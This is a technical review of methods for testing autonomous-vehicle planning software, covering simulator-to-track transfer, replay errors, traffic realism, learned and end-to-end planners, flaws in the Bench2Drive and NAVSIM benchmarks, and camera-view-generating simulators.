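Repeating a simulated failure with a real car is the most direct way to find out whether it would happen outside the simulator. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using Apollo 3.5 at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In their scenario, the ego vehicle turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates partway and walks on.

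They described the scenario in Scenic, the scenario language, and varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the stop lasted. VerifAI, a testing toolkit, chose these values, ran the whole driving system in a simulated copy of the site, and scored each run. A run was unsafe if the centers of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 meters of each other. Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2% were unsafe.

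Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases for the track: two failures, three that were safe but close to failure, and two that were safe by a wide margin. A motorized platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

| Result in simulation | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance on the track | Unsafe track runs |
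|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Failure 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs based on simulated failures were unsafe on the track, compared with one of the 15 based on simulated successes. One of those five ended in a collision with the dummy. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so the simulator helped to pick out dangerous cases.

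The percentages (62.5% and 93.3%) are much less certain. With eight runs, the true share of failures that carry over could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. Both failures came from a single cluster, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce the others.

The one unsafe run among the simulated successes matters because simulated successes are so common. If one in 15 of all simulated successes were unsafe in reality, the simulator would miss about five times as many unsafe runs as it caught. The real rate is probably lower, since ten of the 15 runs came from marginal cases. But testers who take only simulated failures to the track won't find out how many failures the simulator misses.

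### Why some results did not carry over

Fremont and colleagues list several differences between the simulated and real tests that could have changed the outcome. GPS errors could shift the car's starting position. The dummy's platform could not start automatically at the right time, so a person triggered it when a countdown ended. The simulated lidar returned fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulator.

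To separate these causes, the researchers took the pedestrian's actual timing from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They compared the car's trajectories by their worst mismatch in position or time, counting 1 meter or 1 second as 1. The simulations differed from the track runs by 5 to 11 and from one another by 1 to 4. Correcting the pedestrian's timing therefore did not remove the gap, and Apollo's behavior varied even between repeats of the same simulated scenario. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modeled a slight uphill slope inaccurately.

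The recordings suggested a cause for each of the six unsafe track runs. In four runs, the planning module failed because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The remaining run ended in a collision after a perception failure, when Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A planner test with perfect inputs might have found the four planning failures, but it would have missed the cause of the only collision.

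### When a replay changes the drive

Testers often turn a recorded drive into a simulation. Wagner, Groh and colleagues found that this can change what the car does (*Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving*, 2019). Their prototype was driving itself at 100 km/h when another car cut in from the left and braked. The prototype braked and stayed in its lane. When they recreated the encounter in a simulator with the same driving software, the simulated car reacted about a second earlier and moved into the left lane.

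The main cause was the quality of the inputs. On the road, the sensors placed the other car about 1.4 meters too far away, which at 100 km/h explains a delay of only 0.05 seconds. More importantly, the sensors reported changes in the other car's speed and heading late, since such systems often have to calculate both from a series of positions. When the researchers converted the recording into a scenario, they fitted a smooth path to the positions and derived the speed from it. This removed the delay, so the simulated car received data on the other car's braking sooner.

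The replay also made the encounter look safer. The researchers' measure of accident risk was more than ten times as high for the original drive as for either of two replays, one based on the car's own sensors and the other on precise reference data. They then created 300 variations of the encounter, most of which had a risk close to that of the replay. An error in a replay can therefore carry over into hundreds of variations built on it.

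This was a single cut-in with one prototype, so it doesn't show how often replays go wrong. Wagner and colleagues suggest adding a sensor model that reproduces the delays. In a planner test, a perception error model could do this. DeFT, the open-loop replay method described earlier, largely avoids the problem because it gives the planner the messages recorded on the original drive, including their delays.

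### How realistic simulated traffic is

Both the estimated crash rate and the chance that a simulated failure would also happen on a real road depend on how the simulated road users behave. Some faults in their behavior are easy to see. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2021) note in *ViSTA* that a simulator often used with Apollo moved scripted vehicles in straight lines between waypoints, so a vehicle with widely spaced waypoints did not move like a real one.

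Subtler faults require a statistical comparison with recorded traffic. One common measure is the KL divergence, which is also the basis of the PKL score for perception errors. Here it compares how often a feature, such as a gap of a certain length, occurs in real traffic and in the simulation. Zero again means a perfect match. If 10% of real gaps are short but only 2% of simulated ones are, the divergence is about 0.08. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) uses KL divergence to compare features of generated crashes with those of real ones.

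An overall score like this can hide the behavior that matters most for safety. Suppose real drivers brake as hard as possible in 1 in 100,000 situations, and simulated drivers do so in 1 in a million. Hard braking is then ten times too rare in the simulation, but the divergence is only 0.000014, which looks almost perfect. Testers therefore need to compare crashes and near misses separately from ordinary driving.

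In 2026, Liu and colleagues compared crashes in the TeraSim simulator with real ones. Their simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, and real drivers in Michigan had 3.00. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to real data from Ann Arbor. Older traffic models match real crashes much less closely, since many of them never produce one. However, TeraSim lets users adjust the probability of each hazard until the crash rate fits real statistics, so a match may partly reflect that adjustment. Liu and colleagues also had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

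A simulator that reproduces the crash rate of human drivers may still get a self-driving car's crash rate wrong. If the planner brakes in places where people don't, recordings of human traffic may contain few examples of how the driver behind would respond.

Sun, Yan and colleagues report that most of the learned traffic models they reviewed were limited to short stretches, such as 8 seconds, or to particular regions. Models that generate driving video produce more impossible movements as the simulation gets longer. An 8-second model may be enough to test a cut-in, but estimating a crash rate per mile requires simulated traffic that stays realistic for a whole trip.

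The seconds before a crash are also hard to model. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), simulated drivers may stay aggressive throughout, make no emergency response, or move their vehicles in physically impossible ways. Real drivers often brake or swerve at the last moment. A simulation without those reactions will tend to turn near misses into crashes and make other crashes more severe. The paper's method, CrashSim, retrieves similar real crashes and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles.

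### Language models as judges of realism

Some researchers have asked language models whether a scenario is realistic. In *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took scenarios from the DeepScenario dataset and made slightly altered copies, for example by changing a vehicle's position by 1%. Their tool, DriveRLR, turned each scenario into text and asked a model several times whether the scenario was realistic.

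| Model | Correct answers | Consistency score (−5 to 20) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 10.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80% | 12.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74% | 12.9 |

The answers also depended on the road. GPT-5's consistency score was 16.9 on one road and 7.2 on another.

These results don't show that a model can tell realistic from unrealistic traffic. Wu and colleagues treated every scenario as realistic, so a model that always answered "realistic" would have scored 100%. They relied on constraints built into the dataset's generator for this, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been right. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A useful test would need to mix recorded drives with scenarios that contain known faults.

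Wu and colleagues suggest using the models' judgments to guide scenario generation. This could help developers remove impossible scenarios before spending time on them. The judgments would not provide the weights for importance sampling, because a realistic cut-in can still happen only once in 10 million miles.

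## Testing planners that are learned or merged with perception

Most methods described so far need a planner that takes a list of objects, and some also need human-readable code. A planner trained from data has no readable rules, and a system that merges planning with perception may have no place to insert a list of objects. The developer's choice among three designs determines how much the planner can still be tested separately.

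In the most conventional design, a neural network replaces the planner's rules but still receives objects from a perception module, as in Autoware's Diffusion Planner. The second design is a jointly trained system with readable outputs. Its parts pass each other embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning is learned during training, but it also outputs something people can read, such as boxes around vehicles. UniAD, an academic system from 2023, is a much-tested example. The third design is a single network that turns sensor data into a trajectory, with nothing in between that a tester can easily interpret.

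| Method | Learned planner with object inputs | Joint training with readable outputs | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-level simulator | Works | Works only if the planning part can run without embeddings | Doesn't work |
| Frame replay | Works if random numbers stay the same | Can replay embeddings, but only in the same version of the network | Can replay only sensor recordings |
| Perception error model | Works | Works only if the plan depends on the readable objects | Has no object list to alter |
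| Closed-loop search | Works | Usually needs generated sensor data | Needs generated sensor data |
| Oracles based on the car's motion | Work | Work | Work |
| Code coverage | Reveals little | Reveals little | Reveals little |

Code coverage fails for all three because a neural network does much the same arithmetic on every frame, so one frame of an empty road can run nearly all of its code. The car's behavior depends on the network's weights, and small changes to them can affect it a great deal. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that can keep a car in its lane but can't turn at intersections. They added a small network to read the route and retrained the planning layers, which shifted the trained weights by only 3.9% overall. In a simulated test of 433 scenes, failures fell from 247 to about 35.

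Weight coverage doesn't scale to such networks either. Laurent and colleagues' method needed more than 400 runs for a planner with six weights. It would need more than a billion runs for the 16.2 million weights in openpilot's planning layers.

### Editing the inputs of a learned planner

A tester can still learn a lot about a learned planner by changing one object at a time. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, trained a planner on about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner for the CARLA simulator. It scored 92.4 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes, compared with 97.0 for PDM-Lite. They then edited a scene in which construction blocks the ego vehicle's lane:

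- They moved the construction into the opposite lane. The planner still swerved as if it were in the ego vehicle's lane.
- They moved it to the right of the lane. The planner swerved again.
- They left the warning sign in the lane but removed the cones behind it. The planner drove at the sign.
- They started the car closer to the construction. The planner didn't steer more sharply, and its path hit the obstacle.

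The planner had apparently learned to respond to cones with a fixed maneuver. It still scored high because CARLA's construction sites all look much the same. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that such experiments are much harder with a system that takes camera images or lidar data, since the tester has to alter the sensor data convincingly and then can't be sure whether perception or planning caused the response.

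The proposed remedy is more varied training data. Retraining can change the planner's behavior everywhere, so a developer has to rerun old tests that a small change to a rule-based planner might not have affected.

Testers also need to know what data the planner trained on, because a planner can look better when the test resembles its training. When Gerstenecker and colleagues left out training data from the town that contained their long test routes, the score on those routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4, though some of that drop may have come from having less varied data overall.

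### Waymo's combination of embeddings and objects

A tester can read the object list in a jointly trained system, but editing it may not change the plan, because the planning part may rely on embeddings instead. Nobody knows which numbers in an embedding to change to move a pedestrian 2 meters to the left. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that UniAD performs perception and prediction well but makes little use of the results when it plans.

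Waymo also combines the two kinds of output. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company blog post from December 2025, its system works as follows:

1. A sensor encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces objects, information about what they are, and embeddings.
2. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, examines camera data for rare situations. If a vehicle is on fire next to an open lane, this model can suggest another route.
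3. A decoder uses both sets of results to predict what other road users will do, map the road and generate trajectories.
4. A separate layer in the car checks those trajectories.

During training, corrections pass back through the whole model, as they would in a single network. Waymo says the objects and road layout make it possible to check trajectories while the car is driving, run efficient simulations at very large scale, and give the system clear feedback on its driving.

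The post doesn't specify whether the decoder can plan from objects and road layout alone. If it can, Waymo could use most of the planner tests described earlier. If it also needs embeddings, a simulator has to supply them or generate sensor data for the encoder. Waymo can generate that data, since its models turn a compact description of a scene into synthetic camera and lidar data.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) described the checking layer as an independent, AI-based system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer is a good candidate for a module test, and it is easier to judge than a planner because it only has to recognize unacceptable trajectories. A tester could give it one trajectory that passes through a pedestrian and another that stops in time, and see whether it rejects only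 the first.

The layer's protection depends on how independent it is of the planner. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once every 10,000 miles and the layer misses 1% of these trajectories. If the two fail independently, a dangerous trajectory gets through once every million miles. But if half of the dangerous trajectories occur because the encoder missed an object, and the layer relies on the same object list, one gets through about every 20,000 miles. Waymo hasn't published failure rates for the layer or said whether the layer has its own perception. The layer evidently doesn't stop every bad trajectory, because Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026.

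The same concern applies to Waymo's tests. The driving software, the simulator and the "Critic", a program that looks for bad driving, all come from one model. If that model has never learned what a hand signal means, the car might ignore the signal, the simulator might never generate it, and the Critic might not flag the mistake. Waymo acknowledges that without a good Critic, the driving software could end up "grading its own homework". Recordings from the road and human reviewers provide a check that doesn't depend on the model.

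### The dispute over end-to-end systems

In its August post, Waymo argues against "pure" end-to-end systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering. Waymo says people can't easily understand how such a network decides, and calls the separate checking layer "non-negotiable" for driverless cars at scale. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said Waymo had tried such systems and they could not meet its safety standard, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Neither the post nor the article gives test results for the systems Waymo rejected. Axios also notes that Waymo's long head start in testing and driving would give it an advantage under the safety standards it favors.

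Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, made the company's published case for a single network in October 2025. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, by qwagrox, reproduces his list of reasons, including that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is "ill-defined". He thinks trade-offs such as whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane are easier to learn from human driving than to write as rules. He also says that one network is easier to extend to rare situations and has a predictable response time, though he concedes that modular systems may be easier to debug at first.

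Tesla has an interest in this argument too. It relies on cameras, without the lidar that Waymo uses, and its huge fleet gives it an advantage with a method that improves with more data. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports Elluswamy's figure of 500 years of driving data a day. It also describes Tesla's tools for testing its network, including a simulator that generates camera views in response to the car's actions.

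Wayve, a British company, makes a similar case. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, expected one large network to outperform hand-coded modules and adapt to new cars and cities within weeks (Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*). *Reimagining the road to self-driving cars*, a page from Wayve investor SoftBank Vision Fund, adds that he expected the approach to be cheaper. Quick adaptation and lower cost matter to a company that wants to supply many carmakers. In 2026, Wayve began carrying Uber passengers in London with a licensed driver supervising each car (IoT Insider), so it doesn't yet have a record of driverless service there to compare with Waymo's.

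Nvidia promotes the approach under the name "AV 2.0". In Nvidia's *AV 2.0, the Next Big Wayve in Self-Driving Cars*, Kendall says generated scenes, such as a crowd of pedestrians in snow, will help validate these systems. Nvidia sells the chips that train and run large networks, so it benefits if carmakers adopt such networks.

The puddle is a strong example because no planner can respond well to one if it relies on an object list with no entry for puddles. A planner test that uses the same list can't reveal the problem. Developers could add puddles to the list, but something else would still be missing. Waymo's design partly addresses this criticism, since its embeddings can carry information that the object list leaves out. The remaining disagreement is whether a system should also produce objects and have a separate layer check its plans.

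Keeping the objects makes testing easier and lets the layer check plans against them. But a layer that receives only objects might reject a sensible detour around a puddle, because the oncoming lane is off limits and the puddle isn't among the objects. The companies have not published a test of both designs on the same roads, so their arguments don't show which is safer.

### Bench2Drive and what its scores hide

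Researchers can compare merged systems on public benchmarks. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes in CARLA, covering 44 kinds of situation, with traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation:

$$\text{driving score} = \text{route completion} \times \prod_j p_j$$

Wang and colleagues list penalty factors of 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that does both but finishes the route scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 42.

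In October 2026, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues showed that part of the score can come from the benchmark's software. Its default controller often steers toward the next point on the route instead of following the path a system has planned. In some scenarios, it did so in more than half of the frames. They turned this behavior off, then corrected the spacing of the route points to match the systems' training data.

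| Driving score on ten routes | Default | Controller corrected | Route points also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| VAD, a similar system | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
| Constant speed, no sensor data | 48.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

The last program drove at 5 m/s toward the route points and ignored everything else, yet it scored within five points of both systems. The sample is small, and Wang and colleagues report that repeated runs of one model can differ by about five points, but UniAD's score fell by much more than that.

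The benchmark's comfort score was also misleading. It used the wrong sampling rate and mixed up degrees and radians, so it marked almost all movement as uncomfortable. It also scored each second separately, which rewarded cars for standing still. Across eight systems, the correlation between comfort and time spent stationary was 0.97. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fixed the errors and scored comfort by distance, the correlation fell to 0.06.

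Some results remain valid despite these problems. Of the eight systems, only UniAD and VAD used the faulty controller. In the researchers' new runs on all 220 routes, TFv6, a more recent system, scored 94.5, close to the 96.6 for PDM-Lite, which receives perfect object data. UniAD scored 37.6 with the corrections. However, the researchers did not check whether the route points suited the other six systems.

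### NAVSIM and systems that drift off course

NAVSIM scores a single 4-second plan using recorded sensor data, so it needs less computation than a full simulator. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of eight merged systems, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive's, where 1 is a perfect match. The component of the score that measures progress along the route predicted the Bench2Drive ranking better than the component for avoiding collisions, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.45. Nearly all the systems had similar collision scores, so those scores did little to distinguish them.

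The second version of NAVSIM uses the method from Cao and colleagues described earlier, which also tests a system from slightly different positions. For a merged system, this requires generating camera images from up to 2 meters to either side of the human driver's path. In their comparison with nuPlan, each scenario required about 13 plans, compared with 80 in a closed-loop test.

The generated images also offer a way to separate perception problems from planning problems in a merged system. Cao and colleagues used LTF, a system that outputs a readable map of roads and vehicles along with its plan. They scored both outputs, each out of 100:

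| Images | Map accuracy | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Real, from the recorded position | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Generated, from the recorded position | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Generated, from nearby positions | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Generating the images made the map less accurate but barely affected the plans. The plans got much worse when the car was moved, even though the map hardly changed. The problem therefore seems to lie mainly in planning, although some of the new positions may be harder for any planner. Testers of a single network without a readable map would have seen only the drop in the planning score.

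DrivoR, the leading camera-based system in March 2026, scored 54.5 on a difficult set of scenes in the new version of NAVSIM. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from the nuPlan tests, scored 56.6 with perfect object data. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports that DrivoR came close to human performance on the first version of NAVSIM.

### Simulators that generate camera views

A closed-loop test of a merged system needs new sensor data whenever the car leaves the recorded path. AlpaSim, a simulator from Nvidia, builds a 3D model of the scene from a recorded drive. *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains that AlpaSim tracks the simulated car's position and generates the image each camera would capture from there. The system plans from those images, the car moves, and the simulator generates the next set.

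In November 2026, Gao and colleagues ran several systems on the first version of NAVSIM, on AlpaSim, and on two other simulators that generate camera views, HUGSIM and Odyssey. A scene in AlpaSim scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 meters from its route. Otherwise, the score depends on progress.

| System | NAVSIM (0–100) | AlpaSim (0–1) | HUGSIM (0–1) | Odyssey (0–100) |
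|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 13.6 |
| TransFuser, retrained in AlpaSim | 88.6 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji, retrained in AlpaSim | 88.5 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 49.4 |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 11.2 |

DrivoR had the best NAVSIM score but got zero in half of the AlpaSim scenes. In about two-thirds of those failures, it left the road or its route. NAVSIM's 4-second test ends before small steering errors grow large enough to cause such failures.

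These results don't necessarily contradict the 0.90 correlation, because the two studies compared different things. Wang and colleagues combined published results, so a method's two scores could come from networks trained on different data. Gao and colleagues ran the same trained networks on every benchmark. A method that produces a good NAVSIM system may also produce a good Bench2Drive system, even if the NAVSIM system drives badly in an unfamiliar simulator.

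The AlpaSim column also favors the two systems trained on its scene data. Gao and colleagues tested on different scenes, but they chose their final training method partly by its results there. The AlpaSim competition provides better evidence, since Lao Siji placed third on scenes its developers couldn't use for tuning. WA-JEPA matched the two retrained systems on HUGSIM, where neither of them had trained. But Aghajanzadeh and colleagues note that HUGSIM scores the planned trajectories instead of the path the car drives. The retrained systems did better again on Odyssey, though Lao Siji's training data included drives from 68 of the 100 routes.

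Lao Siji's results also support keeping some readable outputs. Its network estimates where the vehicle ahead is, and a hand-written rule uses the estimate to limit the car's speed. Without that limit, failed AlpaSim scenes rose from about 35 to 103, mostly because the car ran into vehicles in front of it. A tester could check the rule separately by giving it a list of distances and speeds.

Reconstructed scenes are limited to places that somebody has recorded. Nvidia's OmniDreams instead uses a generative model to produce the camera views. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compared it with reconstructed scenes in AlpaSim and found that both ranked four driving systems in the same order by number of incidents. Three of the four were the same model with one, two or four cameras. The simulated cars also stayed close to the recorded path, where reconstruction works best, so the result is weaker evidence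 for cases where a car swerves.

The comparison was also between two simulators. Cao and colleagues likewise do not claim that NAVSIM scores predict performance on real roads. To test whether they do, researchers would need to run the same version of a system in a simulator and in a car on the same roads, and compare how often and where it fails.
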